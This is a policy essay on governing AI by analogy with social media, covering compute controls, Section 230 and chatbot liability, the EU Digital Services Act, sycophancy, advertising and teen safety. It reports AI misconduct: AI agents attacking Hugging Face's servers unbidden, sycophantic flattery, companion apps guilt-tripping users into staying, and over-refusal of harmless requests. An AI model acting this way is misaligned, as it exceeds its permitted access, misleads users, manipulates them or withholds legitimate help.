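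### Better algorithms and more computing at run time

Even perfect control of chips would lose some of its value as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today could therefore be matched using less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about two years at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest.

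Better algorithms also help the companies with the most chips, so the largest training runs may continue to produce the strongest models. A moving threshold could continue to cover those companies, but each year more people could afford to train a model with a given dangerous skill.

Developers can also move computing from training to use. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that a model trained below 10^25 FLOP can perform at a frontier level if it reasons at length or makes many attempts at a problem. Developers can also avoid a threshold through distillation, which means training a large model, never releasing it, and using its answers to train a smaller one that falls below the limit. A regulator could monitor run-time computing too, but most AI computing already goes into running models, and much of it is harmless. Barnett sees some reason for optimism because dangerous amounts of run-time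 computing might require large clusters that regulators already watch.

Developers might also spread training across separate sites. According to Ansari, small companies have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. One project exchanged data between sites only once every 38 minutes, so an internet provider would have had little activity to notice. These models are far smaller than frontier models, and it is unclear whether the method can scale to match them.

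### Released weights cannot be recalled

A platform company can withdraw a feature from everyone at once. In November 2021, Facebook announced that it would switch off its face recognition system and delete the face data of more than a billion people. A developer can do the same with a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but not with an open-weight model. Barnett puts the largest open models at about one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to download on a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Once someone has downloaded a copy, they can remove its safeguards, and they keep it even if the developer deletes the original.

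Chip controls provide little help once a model's weights are public. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs for training, but one small cluster can run it. To contain a dangerous open-weight model, a government would have to find and monitor every such cluster in the world.

The nearest equivalent in social media is leaked data. When Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data, it asked for the data to be deleted but had no reliable way to check. Barnett describes the same difficulty with models that a developer has trained but not released. Training normally leaves copies on many machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that all of them are gone. Regulators therefore need to make their most important decision before a model is trained or released.

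### Is this means of control being lost?

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks governments are losing the ability to restrain AI. He lists 15 ways this could happen, from untracked chips to public dependence on AI, and considers five almost impossible to reverse. These include continued progress in algorithms and the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Since nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, he recommends that governments start now to track chips, keep the supply chain concentrated and develop ways to monitor computing, even if they never decide to restrict AI.

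This is an argument for keeping options open, and it is strongest for measures with few drawbacks. A chip registry, for example, is useful even if AI turns out to be fairly safe. Keeping the supply chain concentrated has greater drawbacks, because it also preserves the market power of Nvidia and TSMC and the vulnerability of countries that depend on them.

Other writers doubt that compute was ever such a good means of control. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that governments focus on compute because it suits their existing export controls, which use numerical limits and licensed shipments. Ansari quotes Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, who calls the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and cites Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, who argues that governing AI through compute would require controlling all distributed computing. A small model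 trained on biological data could also be more dangerous than a large chatbot. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits and warn that officials could abuse compute controls, for example to invade privacy or concentrate power.

In late 2026, governments were gaining control over new hardware. Within a few weeks, the United States extended its controls to rented computing, Nvidia made location software compulsory for some customers, and Congress moved towards requiring tracking by law. But none of these measures slows the progress of algorithms or recalls a released model, and Barnett considers those losses of control the hardest to reverse. Chips are therefore most useful for gaining time and learning about the largest training runs, and are a poor basis for permanent control.

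### Why chip controls do little for chatbot users

A company can build a companion chatbot using a model trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP and run it on legally bought chips. If the chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm or shares a user's secrets with advertisers, the harm doesn't depend on how many chips the company has or where they are. Limiting training compute or improving the tracking of chip exports would not add an age check or make the chatbot's advice safer.

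A government could order a cloud company to stop serving a chatbot company that broke the law, or order Apple and Google to remove its app. But it could have done the same to a social media platform, and it would first need a law defining what the company had done wrong.

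## Legal responsibility for user posts and for model outputs

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects American platforms against lawsuits over their users' posts. This protection, known as intermediary immunity, fits chatbots badly because a chatbot's answers are written by the company's own model, not by a user.

### How Section 230 works

Section 230 protects anyone who provides or uses an "interactive computer service", which includes platforms, websites, search engines and hosting companies. A court may not treat them as the publisher or speaker of information from another "information content provider". The statute defines that term as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information (quoted in Eugene Volokh, *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). To be protected,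 a defendant must therefore show that it provides or uses such a service, that the lawsuit treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that somebody else supplied the information.

Because Section 230's definition of an information content provider includes the words "in part", a user and a platform can both count as creators of the same post. Courts look at whether the platform materially contributed to what made the post unlawful. If a user's post falsely calls a dentist a fraud, the site does not materially contribute by changing the font, but it does by adding an invented criminal conviction.

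Section 230 shields platforms from liability for their users' posts because they would otherwise remove many lawful ones to be safe. Congress left the injured person to sue the author instead. The law also protects platforms that remove material in good faith, so they don't lose their immunity by moderating. It doesn't protect them against federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims.

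### One false accusation in four settings

Suppose somebody falsely writes on Facebook that a named dentist has been convicted of fraud. The dentist can sue the author, but Section 230 protects Meta, even if the dentist has told the company that the post is false.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects a platform when its software recommends a user's post. In 2019, two courts decided in *Force v. Facebook* and *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* that recommending users' content is still publishing it, and therefore protected. In 2024, a third court disagreed in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a case about a child who died after TikTok recommended a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves. The court held that Section 230 did not cover the recommendation because it was TikTok's own speech.

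The court in *Anderson* relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided a few weeks earlier by the Supreme Court. *Moody* treated a platform's selection and arrangement of posts as expression that the First Amendment can protect. The *Anderson* court reasoned that if a feed is the platform's own speech under the Constitution, it cannot be purely someone else's speech under Section 230. But *Moody* did not interpret Section 230. The Supreme Court sent the two cases it reviewed in *Moody* back to the lower courts and left open how the Constitution applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. *Anderson* binds only the federal courts in its region. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's review from August, still presents it alongside the two earlier decisions without resolving the conflict. The dentist's chances against Meta could therefore depend on where the case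 is heard.

A search engine that links to the post is protected much as a platform is. An AI-written summary is harder to classify. If the summary accurately repeats the accusation and names its source, the search company can argue that someone else supplied the information. But if the summary confuses the dentist with a convicted person of the same name, the company's software has created a new accusation.

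In 2026, a regional court in Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams, although none of the cited websites did so. The court found that the summaries were Google's own statements. Google had argued that users could check the sources, but according to Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability*, the court replied that the summaries would be pointless if users had to do that. Volokh thinks American law would also allow liability in such a case, although a temporary injunction would probably be harder to get.

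The chatbot is the clearest of the four cases because, if it invents the dentist's conviction, there is no other author. At the Supreme Court's hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not cover the output of generative AI. Three months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared to distance AI companies from broad reliance on the law when a senator asked him about it, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Neither remark settles the question. Gorsuch's comment was not a ruling, and the Court decided *Gonzalez* without interpreting Section 230.

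In March 2026, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, decided two cases on the same day about fraudulent investment advertisements on Meta's platforms. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes both. In *Suddeth*, the victims complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and Seeborg found Meta immune under Section 230. In *Bouck*, the victims alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text, and he refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. But he dismissed *Bouck* in June because of the same allegation. If Meta had helped to make false statements that led people to buy shares, federal securities law barred the suit under state law.

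### Losing immunity does not mean losing the case

Even without Section 230's protection, an AI company has the ordinary defences of anyone accused of defamation. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a case over false statements by ChatGPT. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, two of the court's reasons were that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact, and that OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors showed it had not been negligent.

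The first reason may not apply to other cases. People increasingly use chatbots to find facts, and a general warning that a model can make mistakes doesn't identify which statements are wrong. In July 2026, a Delaware judge allowed the conservative commentator Robby Starbuck to continue suing Google, whose AI had allegedly generated claims that he had committed sexual assault and other crimes. Google also relied on its warnings, but the judge said she could not assess them until she knew who had seen them, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026).

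*Starbuck* also shows how hard it is to prove publication when every answer is private. Starbuck alleges that 2,843,917 users received false statements about him, but he got that number from Google's AI. Google objected that he could not claim that its AI habitually produces falsehoods and also rely on its output. The judge accepted the allegation because Delaware requires only that allegations be conceivable at this stage. Starbuck will eventually need better evidence, most of which Google holds.

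### Arguments for protecting some outputs

The case for immunity is stronger when a chatbot quotes a newspaper article word for word, or corrects the grammar of a letter its user supplied, than when it invents a conviction. In the first two cases, somebody else provided any unlawful statement. Goldman's blog suggests reading *Bouck* to mean that Section 230 would still cover text repeated verbatim but not new text.

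AI companies could also argue that everything a model writes is a remix of other people's words in its training data. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* responds that this argument should fail when the false claim did not exist anywhere before the chatbot made it. It also borrows Volokh's point that people learn their words from others too, and are still responsible for the accusations they make with them. This reply is convincing for invented facts but weaker when a model faithfully summarizes a newspaper article that turns out to be wrong.

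The policy argument for immunity applies to AI companies better than the legal one does. An AI company that had to pay for every false statement might make its chatbot refuse to discuss living people, just as a platform liable for its users' posts might remove too many of them. Volokh objects that Section 230 at least lets the injured person sue the post's author. If the law protected AI companies as well, nobody would be liable for an accusation that a model invented. One compromise, based on another of his arguments, would make a company liable if someone alerts it to a specific falsehood and it does not take prompt and reasonable steps to stop the model repeating it.

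The First Amendment could protect an AI company even where Section 230 does not. Some argue that a model's text deserves the same protection as a person's because it informs and persuades readers in the same way. Others argue that it doesn't, because a model only selects probable words and has no intention to communicate. That lack of intention doesn't settle the question, since readers can have an interest in receiving information whatever produced it. Even if the output counts as speech, the company could still be liable for it, just as people can be sued for defamation. Courts would still have to decide whether a lawsuit is over the ideas in an answer or the absence of safeguards.

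In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had become obsessed with a chatbot on the Character.AI app. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled that the companies had not shown, at that early stage, that free-speech protections barred the suit (Claims Journal, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit*, 2025). She let most of the claims proceed but dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court decided in this case whether a chatbot's output is speech.

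OpenAI is now raising the same defence in a Florida federal court, where it faces three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. One plaintiff, whose husband died in the attack, says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) reported her reply that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. A week later, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all three suits.

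### How plaintiffs got past immunity

Lawyers for people harmed by social media got around Section 230 by challenging the design of the platforms instead of the posts. Their first case to reach a verdict involved a 20-year-old woman, identified as KGM, who said that she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and endless feeds. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

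On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable. Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube records two separate grounds for this. The jury found that the company was negligent in designing or operating its service. It also found that the company should have known that the service was likely to be dangerous for minors and that users would not realise this, yet failed to warn them as a reasonable company would have. Each was found to be a substantial factor in harming KGM. A substantial factor need not be the only cause, so the jury could find YouTube liable even if it accepted that KGM had other problems.

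The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 percent and Google, which owns YouTube, for 30 percent. On 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused a new trial. She wrote that there was substantial evidence of harm from Instagram's design "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Both companies appealed in July. Meta calls the theory an improper attempt to get around Section 230 and the First Amendment.

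Meta's argument has some force because the design works partly through the content. An endless feed would not keep a child awake if the videos didn't interest the child. Judge Kuhl responded by repeatedly instructing the jury not to base liability on content, but an appeals court may doubt that jurors could separate the content from the design.

Other courts have given plaintiffs more solid support. In April, the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 did not bar the state's claims about addictive features on Instagram (Law360, *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit*, 2026). That decision binds courts in the state, whereas the Los Angeles verdict sets no precedent. In August, the federal appeals court for the western states dismissed Meta's early appeal in a group of thousands of lawsuits. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Section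 230 is a defence against liability, not a right to avoid being sued. A company may therefore have to go through a full trial before it can appeal. The digital rights group EFF warns that websites facing the cost of a trial will take down lawful speech in response to baseless threats.

The design theory has limits. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over children's mental health. The harm to schools is less direct than the harm to children. Companies still face considerable pressure, even without a final ruling. About 1,600 cases were pending in California at the time of the verdict, and Meta later agreed to pay most of the states up to $18 billion to settle their claims, as Outlook India (2026) reported.

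### Why the design theory fits chatbots better

A plaintiff suing a platform over its design must separate the feed from the posts in it to avoid Section 230. A plaintiff suing over a chatbot doesn't have to, because the developer's product makes both the conversation and the features around it. Training that makes a model agree with a user's delusions is a design choice, and so is leaving out a mechanism to end a conversation about suicide. Mondaq also expects more claims that companies failed to warn people about emotional dependence or delusions.

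Many lawsuits over ChatGPT's outputs are under way. In February 2026, a California judge grouped twelve suits against OpenAI under the name "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". The plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Grouping the suits lets one court manage them together but does not settle whether the claims are valid. In April, Judge Seeborg allowed a federal case about a man who killed his mother and himself to continue alongside a similar case in state court. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three more suits from October, including one over the suicide of a 15-year-old who had no history of mental illness. These are allegations, and OpenAI may have good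 answers to some of them.

OpenAI has two main defences that do not depend on Section 230. One, reported in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026), is that ChatGPT is not a product at all, much less a defective one. This matters because strict product liability applies only to products, and can make a company pay for a defect even if it was careful. The argument would not defeat a negligence claim, which is what the Los Angeles jury considered.

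The other defence is that the chatbot did not cause the harm. The family of 16-year-old Adam Raine say in a lawsuit that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. OpenAI responded that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). But those repeated suggestions to seek help could show either that the safeguards worked or that the system repeatedly detected the danger but continued the conversation.

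### ChatGPT under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act also generally protects a host from liability for illegal material that it stores at a user's request, provided it did not know about the material or removed it promptly after finding out. An online platform is a host that spreads users' material to the public. A chatbot fits neither description well, since the user did not supply its answers and usually nobody else sees them.

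The act defines a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites. When ChatGPT gained access to the web, it began to meet that definition. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in October 2025, far above the 45 million threshold for the strictest duties. Lawyers still disagreed about whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links counts as a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it does, because the law should classify a service by what it does for its users.

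On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first chatbot to receive that status. By then, the number of search users had reached 159.1 million. From January 2027, OpenAI will have the same duties as the largest platforms, including risk assessments and independent audits, and it faces fines of up to 6 percent of its worldwide revenue if it breaks the rules.

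The Commission has not fully settled how the act treats conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and has not designated the chat function separately. They think OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function's risks, because the act covers systems related to the designated service. A teenager who confides in ChatGPT is probably not using it to search for websites, so a narrow reading of the act would leave out the conversations that worry people most.

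Chatbots can also come under the act as part of a platform. X was already subject to the strictest duties when it added the chatbot Grok, and The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that the Commission was already investigating Grok under the same law. A companion app with its own model and no search function might not be covered by either route.

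Designation as a very large online search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act requires a company to manage risks but doesn't give it immunity from liability for false answers its model generates. Google Search has been designated since 2023, and a Munich court still held Google responsible for its AI summaries.

### Removing posts and refusing requests

Most content moderation on a platform happens after a user posts something. Other users report it, software or an employee judges it, and the platform may remove it or show it to fewer people. A chatbot developer makes most of its decisions earlier. It trains the model on examples of requests to decline and may add filters that check each request and answer before the user sees anything. These general decisions then apply to millions of conversations.

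Refusing a request can prevent harm that removing a post would come too late to stop, but the mistakes are harder to see. Suppose a chatbot gets a million questions about chemistry, of which 100 come from people who intend harm. If it refuses 95 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest, it stops 95 harmful requests and refuses 9,999 harmless ones. When harmful requests are rare, even a low error rate can produce far more wrong refusals than right ones.

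A platform with the same error rates would also make thousands of mistakes, but users usually notice when their posts disappear, and EU law entitles them to a reason and an appeal. As Appel points out, a model may decline without explaining why, or give a vaguer answer that the user does not recognise as a refusal. A student, for example, may conclude that the chatbot knows little chemistry. Rules copied from social media, such as a right to appeal each removal, would miss many of these errors. A regulator could learn more by sending the same set of harmless and harmful questions to each model and publishing how often each one refuses.

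A platform can also judge a post by its context, including the replies and the author's other posts. A chatbot usually has only the conversation and perhaps some memory of earlier ones, so it can't check whether someone who asks about a lethal dose is a nurse. Developers can partly solve this by verifying professionals and giving them wider access, which has no close parallel in the moderation of ordinary posts.

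Errors in a model's general instructions can spread quickly too. In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse Nazis, and critics accused the company of political bias. Platforms had faced similar accusations for years, but usually over how they treated particular posts or people. With Gemini, one set of design decisions affected everyone who made a similar request.

### Harm from frontier AI without illegal content

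In *Beyond Social Media Analogues*, Dickinson argues that courts should develop rules for social media's particular problems instead of comparing it to earlier media, because its features differ too much from theirs. He thinks lawyers' instinct to decide new cases by comparing them to old ones is almost always right elsewhere, because it makes the law change cautiously. He discusses social media laws in Texas and Florida, not AI, but his argument is even more relevant to frontier AI because many of its most serious risks involve no publication.

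When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the harm came from what they did on its servers, whether or not any text they produced was false or offensive. The relevant law concerns unauthorised access to computers. In August 2026, Techdirt reported a federal appeals court's ruling that, under the American hacking law, a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing". That person is fairly easy to identify when somebody tells an agent to break into a website. But nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack, and a law that punishes intentional access may not apply to people who merely failed to prevent it. Hugging Face could still argue that OpenAI was negligent. A law about chatbots' answers to the public would also not cover agents that a developer uses only internally, as OpenAI did here.

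Theft of a model's weights is another harm that content rules cannot prevent, because the thief gains all the model's capabilities without the developer publishing anything. Trade-secret law treats the developer as the victim and lets it sue the thief. It does little for people the thief later harms, or for the public's interest in making the developer protect the weights. A rule requiring that protection would have to set standards for computer security.

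Even when a frontier model does produce text, the text may be lawful. An attacker could split a biological project into dozens of questions and get answers that each appear in a textbook. The same list of flaws in a web browser helps its maker repair them and helps a criminal exploit them. OpenAI's defence in the Florida shooting suits, that a chatbot isn't liable when someone makes criminal use of factual information, would be much stronger here than in a suit over an accusation the chatbot invented. And if the harm is a pandemic, a developer found liable still couldn't pay for the damage, which is the problem Shavell describes. Rules for these dangers need to cover what a model can do, who can use it and how well its developer protects it.

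## Chatbots for the public: engagement, advertising and children

Consumer chatbots are the AI products that most resemble social media. In both industries, a company measures how people respond to its product, changes it to get more of the response it wants, and can earn money from the result.

### From predicted clicks to predicted approval

A platform's ranking software predicts what a user will do with each post, combines those predictions into a score, and shows the posts that score highest. The company also tests changes on some of its users and tends to keep the changes that increase use, because advertisers pay for attention. Angry posts will score well if they hold people's attention, even if nobody at the company wants them to spread.

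Chatbot developers also train their models on people's reactions. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same question, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. Because people often like to hear that they are right, this can produce sycophancy, where the chatbot agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

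Training a chatbot on people's preferences can make it flatter users most of the time, even if people prefer flattery only slightly. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to give a frank answer or a flattering one, and people prefer the flattering one 55 percent of the time. In the usual model of preferences, the flattering answer then scores higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of flattery by *e* to the power of 0.2/*β*, where *β* sets how strongly the developer holds the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. If *β* is 0.1, the odds rise from 1 to about 7.4, and the chatbot flatters the user 88 percent of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and developers can counteract the effect by also rewarding accuracy.

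Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. The best-known case began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more flattering. OpenAI said the chatbot also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. It explained that it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

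Later measurements suggest that the problem went beyond one update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, a sycophantic model made people more certain that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again, so choosing between models by user ratings or return visits would have favored the one that gave worse advice.

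Developers can reduce sycophancy when they measure it. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 was sycophantic in under 6 percent of its answers to prompts designed to elicit flattery, compared with 14.5 percent for GPT-4o. But when the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, so many users protested that it soon brought the old model back for paying customers and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026.

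### What advertising and subscriptions reward

When Sanders and Schneier predicted in 2024 that advertisers would enter chatbot conversations, Microsoft was already showing advertisements in its Bing chatbot. Google has since brought them to AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its chatbot to choose the advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram in most countries. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep advertisements out of Claude.

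OpenAI said it would label advertisements, keep them separate from answers, and not show them to minors or beside sensitive subjects such as mental health. If it does, users should be able to tell a paid message from an honest answer, which was Sanders and Schneier's main concern. The incentive to keep people talking remains, although OpenAI says it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

Subscriptions change that incentive. Suppose, with invented prices, that each message costs the company 1 cent to answer. A subscriber who pays $20 a month earns the company a profit of $15 by sending 500 messages but only $5 by sending 1,500. If a free user instead sees 2 cents' worth of advertising per message, the profit is $5 at 500 messages and $15 at 1,500. The company therefore profits more when the free user sends more messages, and less when the subscriber does.

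But a company that sells subscriptions still has an incentive to make users attached, because it keeps earning until they cancel. If 10 percent of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscription lasts 10 months. If users become so attached that only 5 percent cancel, it lasts 20 months and brings in twice as much revenue. This incentive matters most for companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, which play a friend, a partner or a fictional character.

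*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells in six popular companion apps. In roughly two in five, the companion tried to keep the user from leaving, for instance by making them feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something. In experiments, such tactics increased activity by up to 14 times after people had said goodbye, mainly because they felt curious or angry. One of the six apps never used these tactics, so companion companies can do without them.

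### Teenage use, loneliness and dependence

Surveys find that chatbots are common among American teenagers but disagree about how many use them for company. The Pew Research Center found that 64 percent of teenagers have used AI chatbots and about 12 percent have turned to them for emotional support or advice, according to an Associated Press report in Education Week. The most common uses are looking up information and getting help with schoolwork. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's media use, found in a 2025 survey of 1,060 teenagers that 72 percent had used AI companions at least once. Companions are a type of chatbot, so the two surveys must differ in their samples or in how teenagers understood the questions. Pew's 12 percent is the better guide to how many rely on a chatbot for support, because the Common Sense figure includes anyone who has tried a companion once.

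The best-known trial of emotional dependence on chatbots, by Fang and colleagues (2025), followed 981 adults for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used it more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end, and they socialised less with other people. But participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so lonely people may have used it more because they were already lonely. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier overall.

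Other experiments have found short-term benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues reported that a session with a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person and more than watching videos. The longest of these experiments lasted a week, and the participants were adults. A companion could relieve loneliness each evening while replacing friendships that would have relieved it for longer. No trial has tested this in teenagers over a year or more, and research on social media was at about the same stage when Facebook was new.

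The lawsuits over teenagers' suicides, including those of Adam Raine and the boy who used Character.AI, cannot show how often chatbots harm or help people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. Many of them would have had such thoughts without ChatGPT, but its replies could still affect a large number of people at risk.

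### The New Mexico judgment

Two legal outcomes in August 2026 show what governments can now make a platform do for young users. The first was in New Mexico, where a jury had ordered Meta in March to pay $375 million for violating consumer protection law. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, and ruled on 6 August that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category that states have traditionally used against things like polluted waterways. He compared Meta to a factory whose pollution spreads beyond its own site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026).

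Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to address the harm, including $420 million for treatment. He also ordered monthly limits on teenagers' use, restrictions on notifications and tighter controls on contact between adults and minors, all for five years, according to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*. Meta said it would appeal both the verdict and the ruling.

The judge in New Mexico's case against Meta refused to order changes to the company's algorithm, endless scrolling or autoplay. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds 'historic' victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that he repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment. He also concluded that a 1998 children's privacy law prevented him from requiring stricter age checks. But he ordered Meta to stop its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with minors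 in the state. He could thus restrict what Meta's own software writes to children more easily than how it ranks other people's posts, which suggests that courts may have more freedom to protect children from chatbots than from feeds.

### Meta's settlement with the states

The second outcome was a settlement. In a federal trial that began in California on 18 August, states accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children and of misleading the public about the dangers. The news agency Anadolu reported that four of the states had been expected to seek nearly $200 billion in penalties. On 26 August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years without admitting wrongdoing. About $12.7 billion is guaranteed, and the states receive the remaining $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and make related payments (Meta, 2026).

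Counts of the settling states vary. Twenty-nine states were plaintiffs in the federal case and signed the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026). The California Attorney General's office, in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), listed 51 attorneys general, representing 47 states, Washington, D.C., and three territories. According to News From The States, Meta counted 52 because it included Texas, which had negotiated its own settlement. Including Texas, 48 states settled, all but Florida and New Mexico.

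Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States* confirms that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the federal settlement on the day the parties announced it. It puts the settlement's maximum at $17.1 billion, with about $12.2 billion expected. Texas may account for much of the difference between these figures and Meta's.

The guaranteed payment averages $1.27 billion a year, or about 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Florida's attorney general dismissed the payouts as "peanuts" (Arab News). The new restrictions on teenagers' accounts may matter more, but they leave personalised ranking and targeted advertising in place. Katharina Kopp of the Center for Digital Democracy, a privacy group, objected that the agreement changes the platforms' features but not the advertising business that drives them (Kopp 2026, *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine*).

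The effect of some of the changes will depend on Meta's default settings. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* reports that, according to an internal document from the trial, only 1.8 percent of teenagers used Instagram's optional "Take a Break" feature. The new time limit and night-time block apply automatically, and only a parent can lift them. But teenagers or their parents have to choose the chronological feed and turn off autoplay themselves, and few may do so.

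Meta argues that teenagers restricted on one app will move to another. The Instagram experiment supports this, since adults who gave up Instagram spent all the time this freed up on other apps. If its competitors join, Meta will replace the combined two-hour limit with one hour per app and extend the night-time block from six hours to nine.

### Which of these remedies would work on a chatbot?

Feeds are mostly entertainment, whereas one chatbot may serve as a tutor, a friend and a counsellor on the same evening. The settlement's remedies would affect these uses differently:

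| Remedy on Facebook and Instagram | Homework | Company | Crisis support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours a day in total | Cuts off useful work | May limit dependence | May end a conversation at a bad moment |
| No access from midnight to 6 am | Small loss | Protects sleep | Needs an exception |
| Notifications muted at night and during school | Little effect | Fewer messages that draw the user back | Little effect |
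| Reminder after 15 minutes of continuous use | Interrupts concentration | Worth testing | Could seem like a dismissal |
| Like counts hidden (nearest equivalent: less flattery) | More honest feedback | Less praise and agreement | Less validation of dangerous beliefs |
| Option of a feed without personal ranking (nearest equivalent: no memory) | Loses track of the student's level | May weaken attachment | May miss earlier signs of danger |
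| Option to turn off autoplay (nearest equivalent: no invitations to continue) | Little effect | Easier to stop | May end the contact too soon |
| Stronger age checks | Allow suitable settings | Can keep children out of romantic role-play | Must not delay help |
| Parents told of repeated searches about suicide or self-harm | Little effect | May reveal a problem | May save a life or deter a teenager from asking |

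Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, raised a similar objection to time limits in an Education Week piece, pointing out that teenagers have more beneficial uses for AI than for social media. A company could limit only companionship, much as the Meta settlement exempts direct messages from its limits. But direct messages are a separate part of Instagram, while a single chatbot conversation can move from help with an essay to a personal confession. Software would have to detect that change, and it would sometimes make mistakes.

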